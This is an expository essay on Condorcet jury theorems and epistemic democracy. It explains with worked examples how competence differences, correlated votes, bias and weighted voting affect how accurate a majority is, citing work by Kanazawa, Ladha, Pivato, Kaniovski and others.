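# Voter competence, correlated votes and bias: when a diverse electorate decides better

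## Majority voting on a question with a right answer

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a group that decides by voting gets the decision right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first in 1785. He showed that the majority of a large group can be far more reliable than any of its members. Some political philosophers have since used this result to defend democracy as a way of finding good answers, as well as a fair procedure. Economists and computer scientists also work with it.

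The voters in Condorcet's theorem are interchangeable, but actual voters differ in how much they know, what they know about, which way they lean and whose opinions they trust. The majority in a varied group can be right more often than the majority in a uniform group of the same size, even if every member of both groups has the same chance of voting correctly. Whether it is depends on what varies, and "diversity" has at least four meanings in this literature.

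### Condorcet's theorem

An odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, a and b. One option is correct, and the state is the fact that makes it correct. In a criminal trial, the state is whether the defendant committed the crime. A voter's competence, p, is the probability that the voter chooses the correct option, averaged over all circumstances unless a circumstance is named. Majority accuracy is the probability that more than half of the voters choose the correct option.

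*Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2012) lists the theorem's assumptions. One of the options is correct. Every voter has the same competence, which is above one half. The votes are independent, meaning that, given which option is correct, one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. Everyone votes sincerely, for the option they believe is correct. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) adds that the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. This assumption makes no difference when voters recognise a as reliably as b, but it matters when they lean toward one of them.

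When p is above one half, majority accuracy rises toward 1 as the group grows. When p is below one half, it falls toward 0, so a large group of poor judges is almost certainly wrong. At exactly one half, a group of any size does as well as a coin toss.

The binomial formula gives majority accuracy for any n and p:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of correct votes, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n voters are correct. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three may be the one who is wrong. Majority accuracy is the sum, 0.648.

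The extra 0.048 comes from cases where two voters added to a single voter change the outcome, which happens only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong decision with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference is 0.048, and it is positive whenever p is above one half. The same reasoning covers larger groups, where two extra voters matter only if the existing members are a single vote apart. At p = 0.6, five voters reach about 0.683 and 101 voters reach about 0.98. Accuracy rises much faster with better voters. At p = 0.8, as Grofman and colleagues note, thirteen are enough to pass 0.99.

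The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is more than half. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, discusses an example by the philosopher Barnett in which each voter has a 50.5 percent chance of preferring one of two candidates. With half a million independent voters, the other candidate's chance of winning or even tying is less than one in a trillion. Real elections are often close, so Barnett concludes that the binomial model does not describe them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann regard the infallibility of huge groups as untenable, mainly because voters who have seen the same misleading evidence go wrong together, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups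 tend to do better.

Even people who all want the right outcome may have a reason to vote insincerely. *Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a juror, one of eleven, whose private information points to guilt. This juror's vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. The evidence would then be six to five for guilt, which may be too weak to convict, so the juror has a reason to vote for acquittal. If all eleven reason this way, they acquit a defendant whom each has grounds to think guilty. But this reasoning applies only to jurors who care about nothing except the verdict. In a large group, a vote is so rarely decisive that even a slight wish to vote honestly would outweigh this reason to vote against one's evidence, so assuming sincere voters seems a reasonable way to begin.

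### Votes as ones and zeros

Scoring votes as numbers helps in comparing groups whose votes are more or less strongly correlated. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) score a vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expectation of the score, its average over many decisions, is the voter's competence p. The variance, which measures how far the score scatters around that average, is p(1 − p). It is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and zero for a voter who is always right or always wrong.

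The covariance between two voters is the probability that both are right minus the product of their competences. Two independent voters with competence 0.6 are both right with probability 0.36, so their covariance is zero. If each still has competence 0.6 but both are right with probability 0.42, their covariance is 0.06. They are then also both wrong more often, with probability 0.22 instead of 0.16.

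Correlation puts covariance on a standard scale by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variances. Here it is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. Two voters who are each right with probability 0.6 and always vote the same way have a correlation of 1. A negative correlation means each voter is more likely to be right when the other is wrong than when the other is right.

These quantities affect the majority's accuracy through the total number of correct votes. The expected total is the sum of the competences, whatever the correlations, so it is 1.8 for three voters at 0.6. The variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. For these three voters, it is 0.72 if they are independent, 1.08 if each pair has a covariance of 0.06, and 2.16 if all three always vote alike. When they always vote alike, the majority is only as accurate as a single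 voter, at 0.6 compared with 0.648 for independent votes. If the expected total is above half the number of voters, a larger variance usually makes the total fall below half more often. There are exceptions because the variance does not determine the whole distribution, and groups with different correlations can have the same majority accuracy.

### Four meanings of diversity

The idea that a mixed crowd has an advantage is much older than Condorcet's theorem. In the *Politics*, Aristotle compares the judgment of the many to "feasts to which many contribute", which are better than a dinner at one person's expense. He says the many are good judges of music and poetry because different people attend to different parts of a work and together cover all of it. Aristotle did not describe a voting procedure, and he doubted that the principle held for every body of people. Scholars also disagree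 about how far he meant to endorse it. The comparison fits Condorcet's voters poorly, because they are in effect interchangeable. Arrhenius and Markström start from the point that there is no room for variety when all competences are fixed and equal.

One way to model diversity is to give voters different levels of competence, say 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.6 for all three. Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that such a group does better than a uniform one with the same average competence, provided that the average is sufficiently above one half. This comparison differs somewhat from the one posed at the outset, because the members are now equally good only on average.

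Diversity can also mean weaker correlation between votes. People who reason alike and rely on the same information tend to be right and wrong on the same occasions, and the less a group's members do this, the more diverse the group is. Karge defines this kind of diversity using an opinion leader, a modelled outside source whose judgment each voter copies with probability π. A group with a lower π is more diverse, and "ability" means how well its members judge when nobody influences them. If the voters and the leader all have a competence of 0.6 and π is 0.5, each pair of voters has the correlation of 0.25 worked out above.

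A voter's conditional competence is the probability of voting correctly given which answer is right, and a voter is biased if that probability differs between answers a and b. Someone who votes correctly with probability 0.9 when a is right but only 0.5 when b is right leans toward a, and someone with the reverse figures leans toward b. If a and b are equally likely to be right, both voters have an overall competence of 0.7. A committee made up only of people who lean toward a will do very well when a is right and no better than chance when b is right, whereas in a mixed committee the opposite biases work against each other. Stone and Kagotani (2013), in *Optimal Committee Performance*, used simulations to compare the effects of committee size and differences between members. They found that composition matters little when biases are weak and can matter a great deal when biases are strong.

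The meaning of diversity closest to Aristotle's is different background competence, where a voter knows about one part or type of question that other voters may not. For example, a council of three might deal equally often with roads, schools and public health. Each councillor always votes correctly on two of these subjects and tosses a coin on the third, so each has a competence of 5/6, or about 0.83. If all three are weak on public health, they all guess whenever it comes up, and the majority's overall accuracy is also 5/6. If each has a different weak subject, two councillors know the answer to every question and the majority is never wrong. Three independent voters of the same competence would reach a majority accuracy of only 0.93.

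The second council shows that the answer to the opening question is yes, even though its members are equally competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people can be equally competent for different reasons, so diversity does not imply unequal competence. Unequal competence is better evidence of diversity, because two people with the same background, information and habits of reasoning should be about equally competent. Measuring diversity by the spread of competences would give both councils a score of zero and miss the only difference between them.

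The four meanings overlap in practice, partly because they describe different sorts of things. Correlation is a statistic of the votes, and biases and background knowledge are among its causes. Two voters who share the lean toward option a described above have a covariance of 0.04, and two with opposite leans have a covariance of −0.04. The councillors with different weak subjects also have a negative covariance, although none of them leans toward either option. We therefore cannot tell from a low correlation whether a group has gained by offsetting its members' leanings or by pooling what they know. Arrhenius and Markström complain that earlier work on mixed electorates dealt with the harm done by biases and left out the benefits of different background competences.

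### What a right answer requires

These quantities are undefined unless one option is correct. Goodin and Spiekermann require only a standard of correctness that is independent of the votes. If the right policy were by definition whatever the majority chose, every group would have a majority accuracy of 1, so accuracy could not differ between groups.

Some critics deny that political questions have right answers. In 1958 the economist Duncan Black dismissed the idea of an independent standard for elections, and in 1992 the political theorist David Miller raised a similar doubt. They object that political choices express values or preferences, which are not true or false. Goodin and Spiekermann reply that most political decisions mix values with facts. For example, whether a consumption tax falls hardest on the poor has a right answer, whatever one thinks should be done about it. This reply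 is convincing, but it shows only that the factual part of a decision has a right answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a question can have a right answer even without universal moral truths. A standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided it was in place before the vote. They think badly specified questions are a bigger problem. In a presidential election, the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and a voter might judge one well and the other poorly.

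This ambiguity causes a particular problem when comparing uniform and varied groups. Two people can vote differently because they want different things, without differing in competence, bias or knowledge, but in a model with a single correct answer, one of their votes still counts as a mistake.

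## When independent voters differ in competence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, but members of a real group differ. If their votes are independent, the obvious substitute for the theorem's single competence value is the group's average. In a very large group, accuracy depends almost entirely on that average. Small groups with the same average can differ a good deal in accuracy, and the group whose members vary more in competence often does better. Kanazawa counts this as support for diversity, but Arrhenius and Markström disagree.

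### Average competence in large and small groups

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that as a group grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 if average competence is fixed above one half and to 0 if it is fixed below, however competence is distributed among the voters. For example, if a third of the voters are always wrong and the rest have a competence of 0.8, the average is about 0.53, so the majority still becomes reliable as the group grows.

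The result holds because no single vote has a variance above 1/4. With independent votes, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes (the square root of its variance) is therefore at most 1/(2√n). As voters join, this shrinks toward zero and the share approaches the average competence, whatever mixture of people produced that average. According to a 1998 theorem by Berend and Paroush, which Arrhenius and Markström cite, the group's accuracy still tends to 1 when average competence falls toward one half as the group grows, provided the excess over one half shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

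If average competence is exactly one half, a group's accuracy depends on how competence is distributed, however large the group. Suppose a bare majority of the n voters each have a competence of n/(n + 1) and everyone else is always wrong. The group then decides correctly only if every member of that majority is right. The probability of this is (n/(n + 1))^((n+1)/2), which tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as n grows. In the reverse case, a bare minority is always right and the others are nearly always wrong, and accuracy tends to about 0.39. Owen and colleagues proved that these are the two extremes.

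In a small group, average competence can be below one half while the majority's accuracy is above it, or the reverse. Three voters with competences 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average 0.48, but their majority is right with probability 0.518. Competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52 but give an accuracy of only 0.482. Accuracy can also fall as a group grows, even if its average competence stays the same. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) took a group with competences 0, 0.76 and 0.76, whose accuracy is 0.578. Combining ten copies of this group into one group of thirty keeps the average at about 0.507 but lowers accuracy to 0.557. The theorem guarantees that accuracy will approach 1 as the group keeps growing, but with an average so close to one half, this takes a very large group.

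Dietrich and Spiekermann complain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that theorems of this kind preserve the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but lose the conclusion that groups improve steadily as they grow. A result by the statistician Philip Boland, also from 1989, applies to groups of a definite size n. As Kanazawa reports it, the majority is more accurate than the group's average member whenever average competence exceeds 1/2 + 1/(2n).

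### Equal averages, unequal members

Kanazawa's proof that a group with unequal competences does better than a homogeneous one with the same average takes only a few lines, because Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, had done the hard part. Hoeffding considered independent trials with a fixed expected number of successes, and any range of totals that contains this expected number. The probability that the total lands in the range is lowest when every trial has the same chance of success. (The exception is the range from 0 to n, which the total cannot miss.)

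With an odd number n of voters, the majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of them vote correctly. If average competence is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n), the expected number of correct votes reaches that majority, and a group whose voters are all equally competent is the least accurate of all groups with the same average. The required average is 2/3 for three voters, 0.6 for five and about 0.505 for 101.

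With three independent voters, majority accuracy is

P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Three voters with competence 0.7 therefore have a majority accuracy of 1.47 − 0.686 = 0.784. Competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have the same average and give 1.43 − 0.63 = 0.80. Competences of 1, 1 and 0.1 also average 0.7, but give an accuracy of 1 because the two perfect voters always form a majority.

The gain comes from a lower variance in the number of correct votes. This variance is the sum of the terms p(1 − p), which equals n times p̄(1 − p̄) minus the sum of the squared deviations from p̄, where p̄ is average competence. For a given average, any spread in competences therefore lowers the variance. In all three groups the expected number of correct votes is 2.1, just above the two that a majority needs. Moving from equal voters to competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 lowers the probability that nobody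 is right from 0.027 to 0.015, and the probability that all three are right from 0.343 to 0.315. The probability of exactly two correct votes rises from 0.441 to 0.485. The group loses little when unanimity becomes rarer, because two correct votes are already enough for a correct decision.

| Competences | Average | Variance of correct votes | Majority accuracy | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
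| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.784 | 0.7 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.800 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.864 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.860 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0.325, 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.544 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the condition on the average matters. At an average of 0.55, the expected number of correct votes is 1.65, below the two needed for a majority, so a lower variance can make two correct votes less likely. The group with competences 1, 0.325 and 0.325 always has at least one correct vote, but it has only one with probability 0.675² = 0.456. By the method of Owen and colleagues, this is the worst possible group of three with an average of 0.55. The best has competences of 0.825, 0.825 and 0, and its majority is correct with probability 0.681.

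Feld and Grofman found a different condition under which spread does no harm, and their proof shows the mechanism one step at a time. Take an amount K of competence from one voter and give it to another who is at least as good, by a margin of d. The probability that both are right falls by K(d + K), and so does the probability that both are wrong. It matters only when the remaining voters are a single vote apart. If they lean the right way, the group gains, since the two voters overturn a correct decision less often. If they lean the wrong way, the group loses, since the two rescue it less often. The change in accuracy is therefore

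K(d + K) × (R − W),

where R is the probability that the remaining voters are right by one vote and W the probability that they are wrong by one. If none of them is worse than a coin toss, R is at least as large as W. It follows that spreading competence never lowers accuracy in a group where everyone has a competence of at least one half, however low the average.

In a group of three voters with competence 0.7, moving 0.2 of competence from one voter to another raises accuracy by 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.016, from 0.784 to 0.80. Here 0.7 and 0.3 are the third voter's chances of being right and wrong. Further spreading can't improve on this unless someone becomes worse than a coin toss. The most unequal group without such a voter has competences of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and its accuracy is also 0.80. With five voters averaging 0.7 and none below 0.5, accuracy can rise from 0.837 to 0.875. These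 gains are modest. Reaching perfect accuracy, with competences of 1, 1 and 0.1, requires a member who is wrong nine times out of ten.

Kanazawa's result compares unequal groups only with equal ones. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Gleser, 1975), which has the same title as Hoeffding's paper, compares unequal groups with one another. One group majorizes another of the same size and average competence if its best member is at least as competent as the other's best, its best two together are at least as competent as the other's best two, and so on. Gleser's theorem implies that the majorizing group is at least as accurate under majority voting if the average competence is at least 1/2 + 3/(2n) for n voters. That threshold is 0.8 for five voters and 1 for three, so the theorem covers groups of three only when every voter is always right.

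Arrhenius and Markström state Gleser's result for groups of any size, which is false without this limit. The group with competences 1, 0.8 and 0.3 majorizes the one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, yet its accuracy is lower, at 0.860 compared with 0.864. They also state Kanazawa's result for any average above one half, but the group with competences 1, 0.325 and 0.325 is a counterexample. Neither error undermines their objection to reading these theorems as a case for diversity.

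### Whether this is a benefit of variety

If a group's members differ in competence but have the same average as a homogeneous group, some of them must be better than that average. Arrhenius and Markström argue that these better members are responsible for the group's performance and that their influence outweighs the harm done by the weaker ones. In the group with competences 1, 1 and 0.1, they say, one can hardly credit the perfect record to the voter who is nearly always wrong.

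When three independent voters each have competence 0.7, their majority decision is correct with probability 0.784. Raising one voter's competence to 0.9 increases that probability to 0.868. Lowering another's to 0.5 then reduces it to 0.80. This loss of 0.068 cancels most of the earlier gain of 0.084, leaving a net gain of 0.016.

The member with competence 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin flip. When the other two agree, they outvote this member, and when they disagree, this member's vote picks one of them at random. The group is therefore exactly as accurate as a random choice between the 0.9 and 0.7 members, which is right with probability 0.80. That is better than the members' average of 0.7 but worse than the best member's 0.9. A group of three voters who each have competence 0.7, by contrast, is more accurate than any of its members.

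The same thing happens in less lopsided groups. *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Berend and Sapir, 2005) quotes calculations by Ben-Yashar and Paroush for groups whose best voter is right with probability 0.8. With two colleagues at 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.826, which is better than the best voter alone. If one of the colleagues drops to 0.6, the majority's probability falls to 0.788, which is worse than the best voter alone.

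Kanazawa's model contains only levels of competence, with no opinions, information or ways of reasoning, and the votes are independent in both of the groups it compares. It therefore doesn't justify his claim that his theorem "lends further support for diversity of opinions and dissent". Making one independent voter less competent while the others stay the same never raises majority accuracy, so having weaker members is never itself the advantage. The councillors with different weak subjects in the previous section are a better case for diversity, because they gained a great deal from their differences although no councillor was better than any other.

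The theorem can help decide how to divide a fixed amount of training among the members of a committee. If an hour of training raises anyone's competence by the same amount, and average competence is high enough, concentrating the hours on some members makes the majority more accurate than sharing them equally. This result concerns where to put expertise, whereas Arrhenius and Markström look for the benefit of variety in how quickly people with different backgrounds learn before they vote.

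### Weighting votes by competence

The group with competences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 does worse than its best member because majority rule gives the 0.5 voter, who is no better than a coin toss, the same weight as the 0.9 voter. A rule that weights votes by competence can avoid this. Suppose a and b are equally likely to be right before the vote, and each voter is as reliable when a is right as when b is. A vote for a by a voter with competence p then multiplies the odds that a is right by p/(1 − p). A 0.9 voter multiplies them by 9, a 0.7 voter by about 2.33 and a 0.5 voter by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

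Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. A voter with competence p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, and the option with the greater total weight wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984) state in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that no other rule is more accurate for independent voters, and cite earlier work by Shapley and by Nitzan and Paroush for the proof. A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, though the power it gives them depends on who else is voting.

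With natural logarithms, the weights in the example are 2.20, 0.85 and 0. The first voter outweighs the other two combined and so decides alone, which raises the group's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90. Three voters at 0.7 have equal weights, so simple majority is already the best rule for them. A voter who is right only one time in ten has a weight of −2.20, so the group should count that vote for the opposite option. This voter is as informative as a 0.9 voter, provided the group knows to reverse the vote.

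For any three voters who are better than chance, majority rule beats the best member if the other two's weights add up to more than the best member's. Because the weights are log odds, this means that the other two's odds, multiplied together, must exceed the best member's odds. A voter with a competence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally competent colleagues need odds better than 3 to 1 each, or a competence above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, the majority and the expert are equally accurate.

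Weaker voters can still affect the outcome when votes are properly weighted. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Simple majority reaches an accuracy of 0.877, which is worse than either of the two experts alone. Under log-odds weights, the experts decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide by majority when the experts disagree. Accuracy rises to 0.927. The weaker members help the group do better than either expert alone because their errors are independent of the experts' and they have a say only when the experts split.

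Using these weights requires knowing each voter's competence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) point out in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that the weights are also not anonymous, because the outcome depends on who cast which vote. That may be acceptable on a panel of forecasters with long track records, but in an election it would violate the principle of one person, one vote. Shapley and Grofman suggest that simple majority may be close to optimal anyway when the group is large.

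### The cost of adding weaker members

If every vote must count equally, the way to keep poor judges from diluting good ones is to leave them out. Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, derived an exact test for whether adding two voters helps. The newcomers can change the result only when the existing members are split by a single vote. They therefore help if the product of their odds of being right exceeds the probability that the existing group is right by one vote divided by the probability that it is wrong by one vote.

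A committee of three voters, each right with probability 0.9, reaches the right answer by one vote with probability 0.243 and the wrong answer by one vote with probability 0.027, a ratio of 9. Two newcomers who are each right with probability 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25, well below 9. Berend and Sapir calculate that adding them cuts the committee's accuracy from 0.972 to 0.943, even though both are better than chance.

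In a group of equals, the ratio is p/(1 − p), whatever the group's size. Newcomers can therefore be somewhat less competent than the existing members and still improve the group's accuracy. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, gives the example of a group whose members all have a competence of 0.7, joined by one person at 0.6 and another at 0.65. Average competence falls, but accuracy rises whatever the group's original size. With three original members, it rises from 0.784 to about 0.796. More generally, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan proved that two newcomers improve any group of better-than-chance voters if their combined log-odds weights exceed the weight of the group's best member.

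Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, studied committees whose competence falls as they grow, and gave criteria and an algorithm for finding the best size. Reviewing this literature in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) note that accuracy may fall at first when much weaker voters join, and that some groups have a best size beyond which adding voters lowers accuracy. The initial fall can be temporary. If voters who are each right with probability 0.6 keep joining three who are each right with probability 0.9, average competence never drops below 0.6, so by the average-competence theorem accuracy must eventually approach 1.

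Revel and colleagues modelled a population with competences spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a congress made up of its most competent members. The most accurate congress is surprisingly large, containing between about 17 and 50 percent of the population, and they conjecture that the figure is close to a quarter. But the gain from making the congress that large is tiny. In a population of a thousand, the nine most competent members would already reach a wrong majority decision less than once in a billion votes. The result is therefore a weak argument for enlarging real parliaments, especially as it assumes independent votes and a perfect ranking of everyone's competence.

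Enlarging a group need not lower its average competence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss this as a reply to the argument that the trade-off between size and average competence favours rule by a competent few. The trade-off arises when a group grows by adding progressively worse people to a fixed core. If selection is anonymous, a larger committee is a fresh and larger draw from the same population, and its members are no worse on average. Berend and Sapir proved that if everyone in the pool is at least as good as a coin toss, randomly drawn committees of odd size become more accurate as they grow, or stay equally accurate if everyone is only that good. If the pool has five people with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, one random member is right with probability 0.78, a random committee of three with probability 0.886 and all five with probability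 0.943.

The best three in that pool would still reach 0.972, so the argument for including everyone depends on whether anyone can identify them. Suppose a selector finds the three strong members with probability x and otherwise picks three people at random. The selected committee beats the full five only if x is above about 0.66. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it realistic to assume that individual competences are unknown, and they warn that proxies such as a university degree may mislead. They also describe a model in which different people's votes are interchangeable as far as the designer can tell. With one further assumption, larger groups are more reliable in this model. However, this reliability is relative to what the designer knows, and it is unclear whose knowledge should count.

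The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens may judge better than others but rejects rule by the competent. He argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the competent are, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. This standard requires more than better decisions. A selector who correctly identified the three strong members 80 percent of the time would improve the committee's decisions, but the two excluded members would still have reasonable grounds for complaint.

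## When votes are correlated

The results on unequal voters assume that votes are independent. But people who read the same news, talk to one another or defer to the same expert usually cast positively correlated votes. A correlation too weak to notice between any two voters can remove most of a large electorate's advantage over a single person. Negative correlation can make a group more accurate than it would be if its members voted independently. The size of either effect depends on how the correlation arises, so groups with the same competences and correlations can differ widely in accuracy.

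### Ladha's lower bound

In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a minimum for majority accuracy that depends only on a group's average competence and the variance of its number of correct votes. As Arrhenius and Markström state it,

majority accuracy ≥ d²/(σ² + d²).

Here σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes and d = n(p̄ − 1/2), where p̄ is average competence. So d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group. The bound applies only if d is positive.

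The proof is short. Let D be the shortfall, the expected number of correct votes minus the actual number. Its average is zero and its variance is σ². The majority is wrong only if D is at least d, and in that case (D + t)² is at least (d + t)² for any positive number t. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability no greater than its average divided by that level. The average of (D + t)² is σ² + t², so

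probability of a wrong majority ≤ (σ² + t²)/(d + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/d, where it equals σ²/(σ² + d²). Subtracting this from 1 gives Ladha's bound.

Correlation enters only through σ². If all voters have competence p and every pair has the same correlation r, then

σ² = n·p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)r).

A positive r increases the variance and lowers the bound, and a negative r does the reverse. The factor n − 1 appears because each voter is paired with n − 1 others, so even tiny correlations matter in large groups.

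For 101 voters with competence 0.6, d is 10.1. With no correlation, σ² is 24.24 and the bound is about 0.81. A correlation of 0.1 makes σ² eleven times as large and reduces the bound to 0.28, well below the 0.6 of a single voter, so the bound no longer shows that voting helps. The correlation must be below about 0.018 for the bound to show this.

If the 101 voters are independent, majority accuracy is about 0.98, far above the bound of 0.81. Most of the gap arises because votes can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose that exactly 50 voters, one short of a majority, are right on 18 percent of occasions and 62 or 63 are right on the others, with the correct voters chosen at random each time. With suitable proportions of these outcomes, each voter's competence is 0.6 and no pair is correlated, yet majority accuracy is only 0.82. The worst pattern for a correlation of 0.1 is similar.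 It has 50 correct votes about 70 percent of the time and 85 or 86 otherwise, so majority accuracy is about 0.30.

Negative correlation can prevent such waste. If 60 or 61 of the 101 voters are right on every occasion, the majority never errs. The correlation between any two voters is then −0.0099, close to the minimum of −0.01. In general, r can't be below −1/(n − 1), because the formula for σ² would then give a negative variance. For a million voters, the minimum is about −0.000001. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that contrarians are scarce because if one voter is right exactly when another is wrong, a third must side with one of them.

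Arrhenius and Markström's claim that more negative correlations are better is true of Ladha's bound but not always of majority accuracy. Suppose three voters with competence 0.6 cast two correct votes 80 percent of the time and one the rest of the time. Each pair then has a correlation of −0.39, the lowest possible, and majority accuracy is 0.8. If they instead cast two correct votes 90 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, the correlation is only −0.25 but accuracy is 0.9. The second group does better because none of its correct votes fall on occasions when the majority is wrong. Both groups do better than three independent voters of the same competence, whose majority accuracy is 0.648.

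### Average covariance in large electorates

As a group grows, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches the average covariance between pairs of voters, because the part due to individual voters shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If average covariance stays at some positive value c, Ladha's bound therefore tends to

(p̄ − 1/2)²/(c + (p̄ − 1/2)²).

With competence 0.6 and a correlation of 0.1, the covariance c is 0.024 and the bound's limit is 0.29. The bound approaches 1 only if c approaches zero.

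Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a much more general theorem whose central condition is that the average covariance between votes tends to zero as the electorate grows. The theorem covers majority votes between two options, plurality votes among several, and the averaging of numerical estimates. With two options, majority accuracy tends to 1 under this condition if every voter is also more likely to be right than wrong in each state of the world, by at least some fixed margin. Pivato measures covariance within each state, which leaves out any correlation that comes from voters' biases. Two voters who are always right have a covariance of zero, although they always agree.

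The condition allows strong correlations between people who know each other. Suppose a million voters each have 150 contacts, and their votes are independent of everyone else's. Even if every pair of contacts has the highest possible covariance, 0.25, the average over all pairs is below 0.00004. Pivato proved that when only neighbours in a social network have correlated votes, the condition holds if the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. A similar result covers correlations that extend to friends of friends and beyond, if they weaken fast enough with distance in the network.

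Discussion before a vote need not violate the condition either. Pivato uses a model by DeGroot in which opinions are points on a scale, and each person moves to a weighted average of everyone's opinions. If each person's total influence stays below a fixed limit, however large the population, average covariance still tends to zero. The model leaves out anything people learn from discussion, so it shows only that discussion need not ruin a large group's judgment.

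Pivato adds that for a large electorate there is no such thing as "too much" negative correlation. Suggestions for encouraging it include recruiting people who think differently, protecting a free press, and having opposing sides argue a case, as in common-law trials. Competing political parties might also produce negative correlation, but Pivato warns that conformity within each party could outweigh it. For example, suppose 101 voters with competence 0.6 belong to blocs of 51 and 50, and each bloc always votes as one. Even if the blocs disagree as often as their competences allow, the average covariance is about 0.04, and the larger bloc decides every vote with an accuracy of 0.6.

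### What pairwise correlations leave open

Calculating majority accuracy exactly requires the probability of every possible pattern of right and wrong votes. Kaniovski uses the term "aggregation problem" for the task of recovering these probabilities from voters' competences and pairwise correlations. The problem usually has many solutions. With eleven voters, there are 2,048 probabilities to find, but the competences, the correlations and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 give only 67 equations.

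Even with only three voters, competence and pairwise correlations don't determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose each voter has competence 0.7, no pair is correlated, and the voters are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Any two voters are then both right with probability 0.49. Let x be the probability that all three are right. Exactly two are right with probability 3(0.49 − x), exactly one with probability 3(x − 0.28), and none with probability 0.37 − x. Probabilities can't be negative, so x must lie between 0.28 and 0.37. Majority accuracy is x + 3(0.49 − x), or 1.47 − 2x, which ranges from 0.73 to 0.91.

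| Number of correct votes | Least accurate group | Independent voters | Most accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.343 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.441 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.189 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Majority accuracy | 0.73 | 0.784 | 0.91 |

Any two members behave the same way in all of these groups, but the groups differ in how the third member votes. In the most accurate group, the third voter is right whenever the other two disagree, so the majority is wrong only when all three voters are. In the least accurate group, the third voter is right whenever the other two are both wrong. This group is therefore never unanimously wrong, but it reaches the wrong answer by two votes to one more than a quarter of the time.

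Positively correlated voters can do better than independent ones. Kaniovski calculates that when three voters each have competence 0.75 and the correlation between each pair is 0.2, the probability that the majority is right can be from 0.7 to 0.9. For three independent voters of the same competence, it is 0.844.

Calculating a single figure requires an assumption about how three or more votes vary together. Kaniovski proves two theorems for groups of equally competent voters, each with a different assumption. The first follows the statistician Bahadur and sets all correlations among three or more votes to zero. Positive correlation between pairs of votes then makes the majority less accurate if voters are better than chance, and negative correlation makes it more accurate. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, accuracy falls from 0.844 to 0.788. But this assumption is consistent only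 with weak correlations, at most 2/(n − 1) for n voters, or 0.02 for 101.

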